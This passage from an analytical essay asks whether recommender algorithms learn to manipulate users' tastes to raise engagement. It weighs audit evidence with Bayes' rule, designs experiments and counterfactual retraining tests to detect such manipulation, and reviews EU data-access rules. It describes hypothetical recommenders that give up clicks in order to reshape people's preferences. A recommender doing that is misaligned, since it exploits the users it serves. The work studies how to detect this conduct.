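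*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) raises the same problem with experiments that, like Meta's, take something away from existing users. It adds that sharing between friends makes the groups less distinct, because people with a chronological feed still see posts that their friends found through the algorithm and passed on. Effects can also spread from one user to another. In a Facebook experiment the paper cites, a message about voting produced 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through people's friends.

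Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect such problems to push most estimates toward zero, though they accept that overestimates are possible. They may be right, but this doesn't tell us how large the true effect is, because an experiment biased toward zero will also find no effect when none exists. Effects that spread between friends probably matter less for Russell's prediction than for teenagers' mental health, because he describes a recommender that changes a user through that user's own feed. The difference between joining and quitting matters equally for both.

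### How far a null result should move belief

How much a null result counts depends on how likely it was if manipulation occurs and how likely if it doesn't. Here manipulation means that a recommender has learned to change users' tastes because doing so raises engagement. Bayes' rule gives

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(result if manipulation occurs)/P(result if it does not)

Suppose, using illustrative probabilities throughout, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that manipulation occurs, which is odds of 1. A sock-puppet audit then finds no drift. The audit could easily miss manipulation, because a script has no tastes to change, so the person gives this result a probability of 0.8 if manipulation occurs and 0.9 if it doesn't. The odds fall to 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the person's probability of manipulation falls to 47%.

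Suppose researchers had instead given real people different recommenders for a long time, then offered them all the same menu and found no difference in what they chose. If this result has a probability of 0.2 if the recommenders manipulate preferences and 0.95 if they don't, the odds of manipulation fall to 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.

Figures like 0.2 and 0.95 can come from the detection rule. A study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect has a 20% chance of missing it. If there is no effect, the study has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and so a 95% chance of finding nothing. But when the effect is far too small for the study to detect, a null result has a probability of about 0.95 whether or not the effect exists, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. This would be true of the 23-minute experiments if effects built up evenly.

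People who start with different beliefs will still disagree after seeing the same result:

| Belief beforehand | After the null audit | After the null preference experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 65% |
| 50% | 47% | 17% |
| 10% | 9% | 2% |

If ten null audits were independent, they would together reduce belief in manipulation from 50% to 24%. But they share a weakness. If the first audit missed manipulation because a script has no tastes to change, the other nine would miss it too. Together they should therefore reduce belief by much less.

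### What has happened to each of the four claims

The claim that recommenders change people's preferences has gained some support, mainly from the changes in opinions and follows on X. Those changes are more likely if feeds can change what people want, but the support is modest because neither change shows what people would choose if they were offered the same options.

The audits mainly weaken one version of the claim that tastes move toward those that are easily satisfied. Russell suggested that these are extreme political tastes, and the cooking result on TikTok and the counterfactual bots on YouTube are evidence against that version. The audits provide almost no evidence against the broader version, because they did not establish beforehand which tastes are easiest to satisfy.

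Audits and experiments on people also provide almost no evidence on whether the change happens because it raises the recommender's reward. The shift on X, for example, was equally likely whether the algorithm had learned to move opinions or was just promoting popular posts, so it isn't evidence for one explanation over the other. Published accounts of deployed systems do count against one version of the claim, in which recommenders give up engagement for weeks to change someone's tastes, because few of those systems optimise for results that far ahead.

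The claim that the change is large has lost the most support, at least for quick changes in political attitudes. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the confidence interval extends only to 0.04. Liu and colleagues calculate that a change of that size would equal 16% of people moving up one step on every five-point question. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations, as on X, would move someone from the median opinion to about the 55th percentile. Large changes over years, or in non-political tastes, are still possible.

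### What sceptics can fairly demand

Someone who accepts Russell's prediction can explain almost any finding. If a feed fills up with extreme videos, they can say the recommender is cultivating extreme tastes, and if it fills up with recipes, that it is cultivating tastes that are easy to satisfy. If the feed stays the same, they can say the horizon was too short, and if people's opinions stay the same, that the experiment was too brief or used the wrong questions. Each explanation is reasonable by itself, but together they leave almost no result that could count against the prediction.

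Someone who thinks a null audit is just as likely with manipulation as without it has no reason to change their belief in manipulation, whatever an audit finds. If the probability of finding no drift is 0.9 either way, the probability of finding drift is 0.1 either way, so by Bayes' rule neither result is evidence about manipulation. Anyone who counted the early, alarming audits of YouTube as evidence for manipulation therefore has to count similar audits that found nothing as at least some evidence against it.

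Sceptics can also hold people to their original claims. Liu and colleagues quote a 2018 article by Zeynep Tufekci in The New York Times, which suggested that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". Russell, too, described harm that was already happening. Claims like these imply large effects on many people, which should be the easiest kind to detect. People who make such claims need evidence of effects that large, and showing that a short experiment could have missed a shift of 0.002 doesn't provide it.

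I think the sceptics are right about this. Believers can reply that the companies have most of the relevant data and publish little of it. That makes the lack of evidence less surprising, so it should count for less against the prediction, but unpublished data is no reason to think the harm is large.

### A prediction that could turn out wrong

The claim that short horizons explain null results can be tested. If recommenders don't shift tastes because they optimise for only a session or so ahead, drift toward tastes that yield more engagement should grow as horizons lengthen, especially beyond the break-even horizon. If a company extended the horizon from an hour to several months and users' feeds and tastes moved no further than before, that would be evidence against the explanation.

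Simulations support the prediction. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the long-horizon recommender changed users' tastes more than the myopic one. Krueger and colleagues tested the idea more directly by replacing population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over the last T steps. The learner gave up immediate reward for later reward only when T was greater than one.

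Population-based training doesn't fit the prediction neatly. Shorter intervals between rounds of selection made the unwanted behaviour more common, and it appeared even when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection was then responding to the same link between successive moves that sometimes misled Q-learning. A fair test of the horizon explanation would therefore change how far ahead rewards count while keeping the frequency of selection the same.

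A longer horizon also makes no difference if there is nothing to gain from it. *Towards Validating Long-Term User Feedbacks in Interactive Recommendation Systems* (2023) tested reinforcement-learning recommenders on standard collections of reviews, with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. Total reward gradually fell as future rewards got more weight. The paper attributes this to users' responses in these data having hardly any long-term effects, so that the extra weight only added noise. Sparr likewise notes that immediate rewards might outweigh long-term planning if the changes in users are small and noisy, and Freitas-Groff expected something close to this in 2021. The result shows that raising the discount factor won't necessarily lead to manipulation, or even to a better recommender. It isn't a direct test of Russell's prediction, though, because existing reviews can't show how recommendations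 would change the people who wrote them.

If a test of longer horizons found no extra drift, people who believe that recommenders manipulate preferences could still explain the result away. As Krueger and colleagues point out, a learner may fail to pursue an incentive because it has too little capacity or training, or by chance. To make their prediction testable, believers would have to say beforehand how capable the learner must be and how much extra drift they expect.

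### Positive findings by the same standard

Strong drift wouldn't prove learned manipulation either. In the illustrative audit, the chance of finding drift is 20% if manipulation occurs and 10% if it doesn't, so finding it would raise the probability of manipulation from 50% to 67%. Even 67% may be too high, because popular content, news events and the audit's script can all produce drift. If drift appears 15% of the time without manipulation, the probability should rise only to 57%.

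A change in real people's tastes would be better evidence. With the figures for the long preference experiment, a positive result would raise belief in learned manipulation from 50% to 94%. But those figures assume that tastes would hardly ever shift detectably without it. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, even the myopic recommender shifted them. If such ordinary influence would produce a positive result 40% of the time, a positive result should raise belief only to 67%, and a null result should lower it to 25% instead of 17%.

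Small experiments tend to overestimate the effects they detect. On X, an estimate for the combined measure of attitudes had to be at least about 0.085 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect were 0.06, every significant estimate would therefore be too high. The published estimate of 0.12 may be right, but the true effect could easily be smaller, and the confidence interval goes down to 0.04.

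Very large experiments have the opposite problem, since they can detect effects too small to matter. A shift of 0.002 standard deviations would move someone in the middle of a population past less than 0.1% of the others.

The Netflix experiment shows that a precise result could easily be mistaken for evidence of manipulation. The improved recommender led people to watch more, rely more on recommendations and choose different titles. Manipulation might have the same effects, but Aridor and colleagues explain them with a model in which tastes never change. In the model, each viewer has a title they would like best, and the recommender either identifies it or falls back on something very popular. As the recommender improves, it finds more of the moderately popular titles that suit particular viewers. Some people who would have ignored the popular title then watch the better match, so total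 viewing rises. In the experiment, viewing did move from the most popular titles toward moderately popular ones. Aridor and colleagues didn't test whether anyone's tastes had changed, so manipulation remains possible, but the results can be explained without it.

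## Design a test that could decide the question

A test of Russell's prediction has to measure people's tastes directly, which the Netflix experiment didn't do. It also has to vary how far ahead the recommender optimises, to separate learned manipulation from ordinary influence. None of the experiments on real people described so far does both.

### Three recommenders and one menu

A platform could run the test in five steps:

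1. Before recruiting anyone, rank tastes by how much engagement they yield, and publish the ranking with the planned analysis.
2. Recruit adult users, show them all the same menu of videos, and record what they choose. Ask them what they would like to watch more or less of.
3. Randomly assign each person to one of three recommenders for six months: a myopic one, a long-horizon one trained on the same data, or the myopic one with random videos in half of its slots.
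4. After one, three and six months, show everyone a new menu, again identical for all groups, and repeat the survey.
5. Move everyone to the myopic recommender for two more months, then show a final menu.

The first two recommenders should differ only in their horizon. Ben Ayed and colleagues gave their reinforcement learner almost the same network as Pinterest's existing model and started it from that model's trained weights, which they say cuts the engineering work from months to weeks. A company could train two recommenders this way on the same logs, one with a discount factor of 0 and the other with 0.9998. For someone who watches 50 videos a day, the second would have a horizon of about 5,000 videos, or 100 days, which is longer than the 60 days in the earlier worked example.

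Pinterest's single-session simulator would be unsuitable for this training because the long-horizon learner needs months of data on the same people to detect changes in their tastes. The company must also avoid using retention to tune the myopic version, since that could reintroduce the long-term optimisation that the experiment is meant to remove.

The random slots make the third group's feed more like one with no selection at all. A completely random feed would be a cleaner comparison, but most people would probably stop using it.

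Each menu might contain 40 short videos, from which people pick ten to watch. The videos should come from little-known creators, with a brief description of each. Otherwise someone might pick a video only because the feed had introduced them to the channel, which would reflect a change in information, not taste. The recommenders must not learn from the menu choices, or the measurement would alter the feeds.

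The surveys ask what people want on reflection, because this can differ from what they choose. If someone picks more celebrity gossip than before but says they would like less of it, the recommender has probably not served them well. The answers from the first survey are especially useful, because approval given after a change may itself be a product of that change. If someone said in the first survey that they wanted to get into classical music, and later did, they had endorsed the change beforehand.

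### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Choices from the menu | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommenders only serve existing tastes | The same in all groups | Feeds may differ, but all groups respond alike to the menu |
| Ordinary influence | The myopic and long-horizon groups move about equally far from the partly random group | No particular pattern |
| A long horizon keeps people coming back without changing them | The long-horizon group matches the myopic one | The long-horizon group visits more but responds no differently to the menu |
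| Learned manipulation | The long-horizon group moves further than the myopic one, toward tastes ranked as high-yielding | The long-horizon group engages more later, perhaps after engaging less at first |

The result would support learned manipulation only if the long-horizon group's choices moved further than the myopic group's and toward tastes that yield more engagement. If they moved further but toward tastes that yield no more engagement, the recommender would have gained nothing from the change, so the change would probably be a side effect. If the long-horizon group moved less than the myopic one, that would count against Russell. This could happen if myopic recommendations were giving people a taste for videos they soon tire of.

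People who visit more see more recommendations, so their tastes could shift more even without manipulation. Suppose the myopic recommender shifts tastes by 0.10 standard deviations and the long-horizon group watches 10% more. If the shift is proportional to viewing, the extra viewing explains a difference of only 0.01 standard deviations between the groups, so a difference of 0.05 would need another explanation.

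If the two groups choose alike, researchers should check whether the long-horizon recommender got more total engagement than the myopic one. If it didn't, it may have failed to learn to plan, and the result would be weak evidence of what a competent planner would do. If it got clearly more and people's tastes still didn't change, it found better ways to increase engagement than changing them. That would be evidence against the prediction, at least for tastes that could change within six months.

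### Measuring whether a taste is easier to satisfy

Russell's version of the argument is about predictability, which researchers can estimate from the menu choices. Carroll and colleagues assumed that the chance of choosing an item from a balanced feed is proportional to

e^(β × match)

where the match is how well the item suits the person's current taste and β is how consistently they choose. Offer someone two videos, with matches of 1 and 0. If β is 1, they pick the better match 73% of the time. If β is 4, they do so 98% of the time. The simulation used both values, for different tastes. If β rises more in the long-horizon group than in the others, its members have become more predictable.

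A simpler method is to fit a model to half of each person's menu choices and see how well it predicts the other half. The model should use the same number of choices from each person and no data from the feeds. Otherwise a group could look more predictable just because the platform has collected more data on it.

Predictability isn't enough, since someone who ignores every video is perfectly predictable but generates no engagement. Researchers therefore also need to measure engagement per item. They can get the ranking for step 1 from existing logs. It's better to compare the same person's responses to different topics they like than to compare cooking fans with woodworking fans, because cooking fans may have more free time.

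Suppose people who like both watch an average of 14 seconds per cooking recommendation and 8 seconds per woodworking one. (The numbers are invented.) Someone who picks five videos of each kind from the first menu gets a yield score of 11. If they later pick eight cooking videos and two woodworking ones, their score is

(8 × 14 + 2 × 8)/10 = 12.8

The experiment's main result would be the difference in average yield score between the long-horizon and myopic groups. Because researchers fix the ranking beforehand, a move toward woodworking would count against manipulation, even if someone later thought of an appealing explanation for it.

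The yield score doesn't account for how many videos are available for each taste. Someone who likes medieval shipbuilding might watch each video for a long time but run out of videos within a week. The last two months of the experiment help address this because everyone gets the same recommender and catalogue. If the group that previously had the long-horizon recommender engages more per recommendation than the group that had the myopic one, its tastes have become easier for the shared recommender to satisfy. If the difference disappears, either the tastes faded or the earlier gain came from the feed.

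### How many people it takes

The experiment could reasonably aim to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, less than half the shift in attitudes on X. An effect of that size would move someone from the median to about the 52nd percentile, and anything much smaller would be hard to describe as the harm Russell had in mind. By Lehr's rule, detecting it takes 16/0.05² = 6,400 people per group. If 20% drop out, the experiment must start with 6,400/0.8 = 8,000 per group, or 24,000 across three groups.

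Those figures assume a shift of 0.05 in the measured score, but ten choices measure a person's taste imprecisely. If half of the variation in scores is due to chance, a shift of 0.05 in underlying taste appears as only 0.035 in the scores, and the number of people needed doubles to 12,800. Adjusting for each person's score on the first menu would reduce that to about 9,600. Longer menus would also reduce the noise, though people get bored with them.

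The partly random group needs more people because it still gets half of its feed from the myopic recommender. If influence is proportional to the share of the feed that the recommender selects, comparing this group with the myopic group reveals only half of the myopic recommender's effect. Detecting half of 0.05 takes 25,600 people per group. A large platform has enough users for all of these groups.

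### Retraining the recommender without new users

Even a clear difference between the groups would leave some doubt about why the long-horizon recommender chose what it did. A second test addresses this directly and needs only existing logs:

1. Fit a model of users that predicts what they choose and how their tastes change after different recommendations.
2. Make a copy in which recommendations no longer affect later tastes.
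3. Train the same long-horizon recommender from scratch in each version.
4. Give both recommenders the same user histories and compare what they recommend.

If the two recommenders recommend the same things, the first one's choices didn't depend on its power to change people. Kasirzadeh and Evans base their definition of exploiting user tampering on this comparison. In their simulation, the run of opposing posts shown to partisans should disappear once recommendations can no longer change users' preferences, because those posts would no longer lead to more clicks later.

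Cutting the link can change even a myopic recommender, so researchers should apply the same procedure to a myopic recommender and check whether the long-horizon one changes more. They should also count the immediate clicks that the long-horizon recommender gives up in the original version but not in the copy. Training runs can differ by chance, so researchers should train each recommender several times in each version.

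With the link cut, tastes in the copy should still change as they would have under some fixed reference feed. If they never changed, the test would also remove the effects of holidays, news and growing older. The copy must also include boredom. Someone who has just watched ten recipes may want a break from them, and a recommender that provides one isn't manipulating them. If the copy left out boredom, this harmless variety would disappear after retraining, and its disappearance would look like evidence of manipulation.

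### How a wrong user model could mislead

In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues could compare the estimates of a learned user model with the true values. They trained the model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. For the long-horizon policy, it estimated that users' chosen items would score 1.28 by their initial tastes, when the true score was −0.08. It estimated engagement at 5.58, when the true figure was 7.49. The model therefore understated both how much engagement the policy gained and how far users' choices moved from their initial tastes. It still ranked that policy below the one with a penalty for changing tastes.

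Training the long-horizon policy inside the learned model gave worse results than training it on the original simulated users. The resulting policy had a lower true engagement, only 6.40, and its users' choices scored lower by their initial tastes, at −1.24.

Real logs are harder to learn from because recommendations both respond to interests and cause them. A man who takes up running will start to watch running videos, and his feed will then show him more. A model fitted to his history may wrongly attribute his interest in running to the feed. A recommender trained on that model would learn to exploit an influence that doesn't exist, and the retraining test would falsely indicate manipulation. Logs also contain few examples of the unusual sequences of recommendations that a manipulative policy might produce, so the model would have to extrapolate their effects on people.

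The test could just as easily clear a recommender that would manipulate real users. In Pinterest's simulator, the long-term profile never changes, so there is no link from recommendations to lasting tastes for the test to cut. Any recommender trained there would pass, whatever it might learn from real people.

The method also needs an assumption about how tastes produce choices. Carroll and colleagues deliberately tried a wrong assumption and found that errors in predicting choices were a good indication of how wrong it was. This helps because real logs record choices but not tastes. The experiment itself provides a better check. Researchers could fit the user model partly to the random slots, where recommendations don't follow interests, and then use it to predict what each group will pick from the later menus. If the predictions fail, conclusions drawn from the model about the recommender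 deserve little weight.

### What could spoil the experiment

If the company redesigns its home page partway through the six-month test, all three groups will experience the change, but it may disrupt a recommender that plans ahead more than it disrupts one that doesn't. The company should keep the training objectives and the interface fixed and record any change it can't avoid.

The test can't freeze the models, because they have to learn about new videos. Eight thousand people don't produce enough data to train a modern recommender, but if all the recommenders learn from users outside the experiment, the long-horizon one can't learn from the effects of its own recommendations. One solution is to assign a million users to each recommender and show menus to only 8,000 of them. This would let the long-horizon recommender learn from those effects, but it would also expose far more people to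 the experiment.

Dropout can bias the result even when the overall rate looks harmless. Suppose 5% more people quit the long-horizon group than the myopic one, and their yield scores would have been one standard deviation below average. Their absence would raise the group's average by about 0.05 standard deviations, as much as the effect the experiment is designed to detect. Researchers should therefore show the menus outside the app and pay people to complete them even after they quit.

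Researchers can limit sharing between groups by assigning whole circles of friends to the same recommender. But friends resemble one another, so each extra person adds less information. For circles of 50 people whose scores have a correlation of 0.01, the number of people needed grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49, from 6,400 to about 9,500 per group. It is harder to stop creators from carrying effects between groups, because they make videos for everyone and may start to imitate whatever does well in one group.

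### Deploying a recommender under suspicion

The retraining test should come first, because the long-horizon group gets a recommender that researchers suspect of manipulating people. Carroll and colleagues mention the high cost and risk of collecting data from real users with unsafe policies, and they recommend estimating the effects before deployment. If the recommender has learned in simulation to give up clicks in order to make people keen on gambling, researchers don't need to test it on 8,000 volunteers.

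Limiting the long-horizon recommender to fairly harmless topics would remove much of the remaining danger. The test could check whether it steers people from woodworking to cooking, which would involve the same mechanism as steering them to the far right. But political tastes may be harder or easier to move than hobbies, so the result wouldn't settle Russell's example.

Participants should know that the feed may change their tastes, but telling them the expected direction would spoil the measurement. An independent board could review the results after one and three months and stop the experiment if people were moving toward things they had said they didn't want. These safeguards would protect participants more than an ordinary product test protects users. Companies already try longer horizons on millions of people and measure only engagement, so refusing to run the experiment would mostly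 leave the other effects of those tests unknown.

### What outsiders can do by themselves

Researchers without a platform's help can't retrain its recommender, but they can compare feeds it already offers. In the European Union, very large platforms must offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), advice from the EU's data protection authorities, say that platforms should honour a user's choice of this feed and stop profiling the user while it is active. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to this feed or the profiled one for six months and show both groups the same menus on a separate website.

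That would be a good test of whether personalised feeds change tastes and in which direction. But it couldn't show whether the recommender had learned to change them to increase engagement, because the two feeds would differ in much more than their horizon. If the platform followed the guidelines, it would also have six months less data on one group, so putting everyone on the same personalised feed afterwards wouldn't allow a fair comparison.

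Sock puppets can isolate one feature of an account at a time. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) ran three pairs of TikTok accounts for ten days. The accounts in each pair had the same interests, but one posed as a minor and the other as an adult, so differences within a pair show how TikTok treats the two ages. Auditors could use the same method to look for the sequences that a retrained model predicts, such as a long run of videos that an account keeps skipping.

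Researchers could also build a small video app and train both recommenders themselves. This would let them control everything, including the horizon, but they would have to persuade thousands of people to use an unfamiliar app for half a year.

### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers another route by letting vetted researchers request non-public data from platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. The rules have applied since 29 October 2025 and in principle cover much of what a study of preference shift needs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, including individual histories of exposure and engagement, data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests of new features. Under the regulation, commercial considerations aren't an automatic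 reason to refuse a request.

In principle, a researcher could therefore request records of past internal tests in which a platform lengthened a recommender's horizon or gave more weight to retention, including what each group saw and watched. Those records would rarely contain a same-menu comparison, but they might show whether the groups responded differently when they happened to see the same videos.

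It is less certain that researchers could obtain training objectives. The regulation doesn't name them among its examples, but it does say that platforms should supply documentation about the data, such as changelogs and descriptions of architecture. A researcher could argue that this documentation includes what a model was trained to maximise. According to a summary of *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026), neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined and aggregated datasets. A platform would probably say that an objective is a fact about its system and not a dataset.

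Regulators have clearer powers. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their recommenders to the national regulator or the European Commission on request. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission can also order access to databases and algorithms under Article 72. So officials could find out how far ahead YouTube's recommender optimises, even if researchers couldn't.

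These rules don't let researchers make a platform run a new experiment. A platform can object that the requested data don't exist, which would be true if it has never trained a long-horizon recommender or shown its users a neutral menu. Researchers also have to show that their work concerns a systemic risk in the EU. That would be fairly easy for political manipulation, but it might not be for a general drift toward cooking videos.

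The route had produced nothing by the autumn of 2026. The European Commission reported 49 applications by 19 May in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reported from a conference talk on 16 September that regulators hadn't approved any, and that the catalogues in which platforms describe their data were still superficial.

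Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most researchers' requests for data because most of the platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions, including independence from commercial interests, adequate data security, and a request no larger than the research needs. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that asked for TikTok data on the day the application portal opened. Nearly four months later, the regulator rejected the request for failing five of the seven conditions, although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the process.
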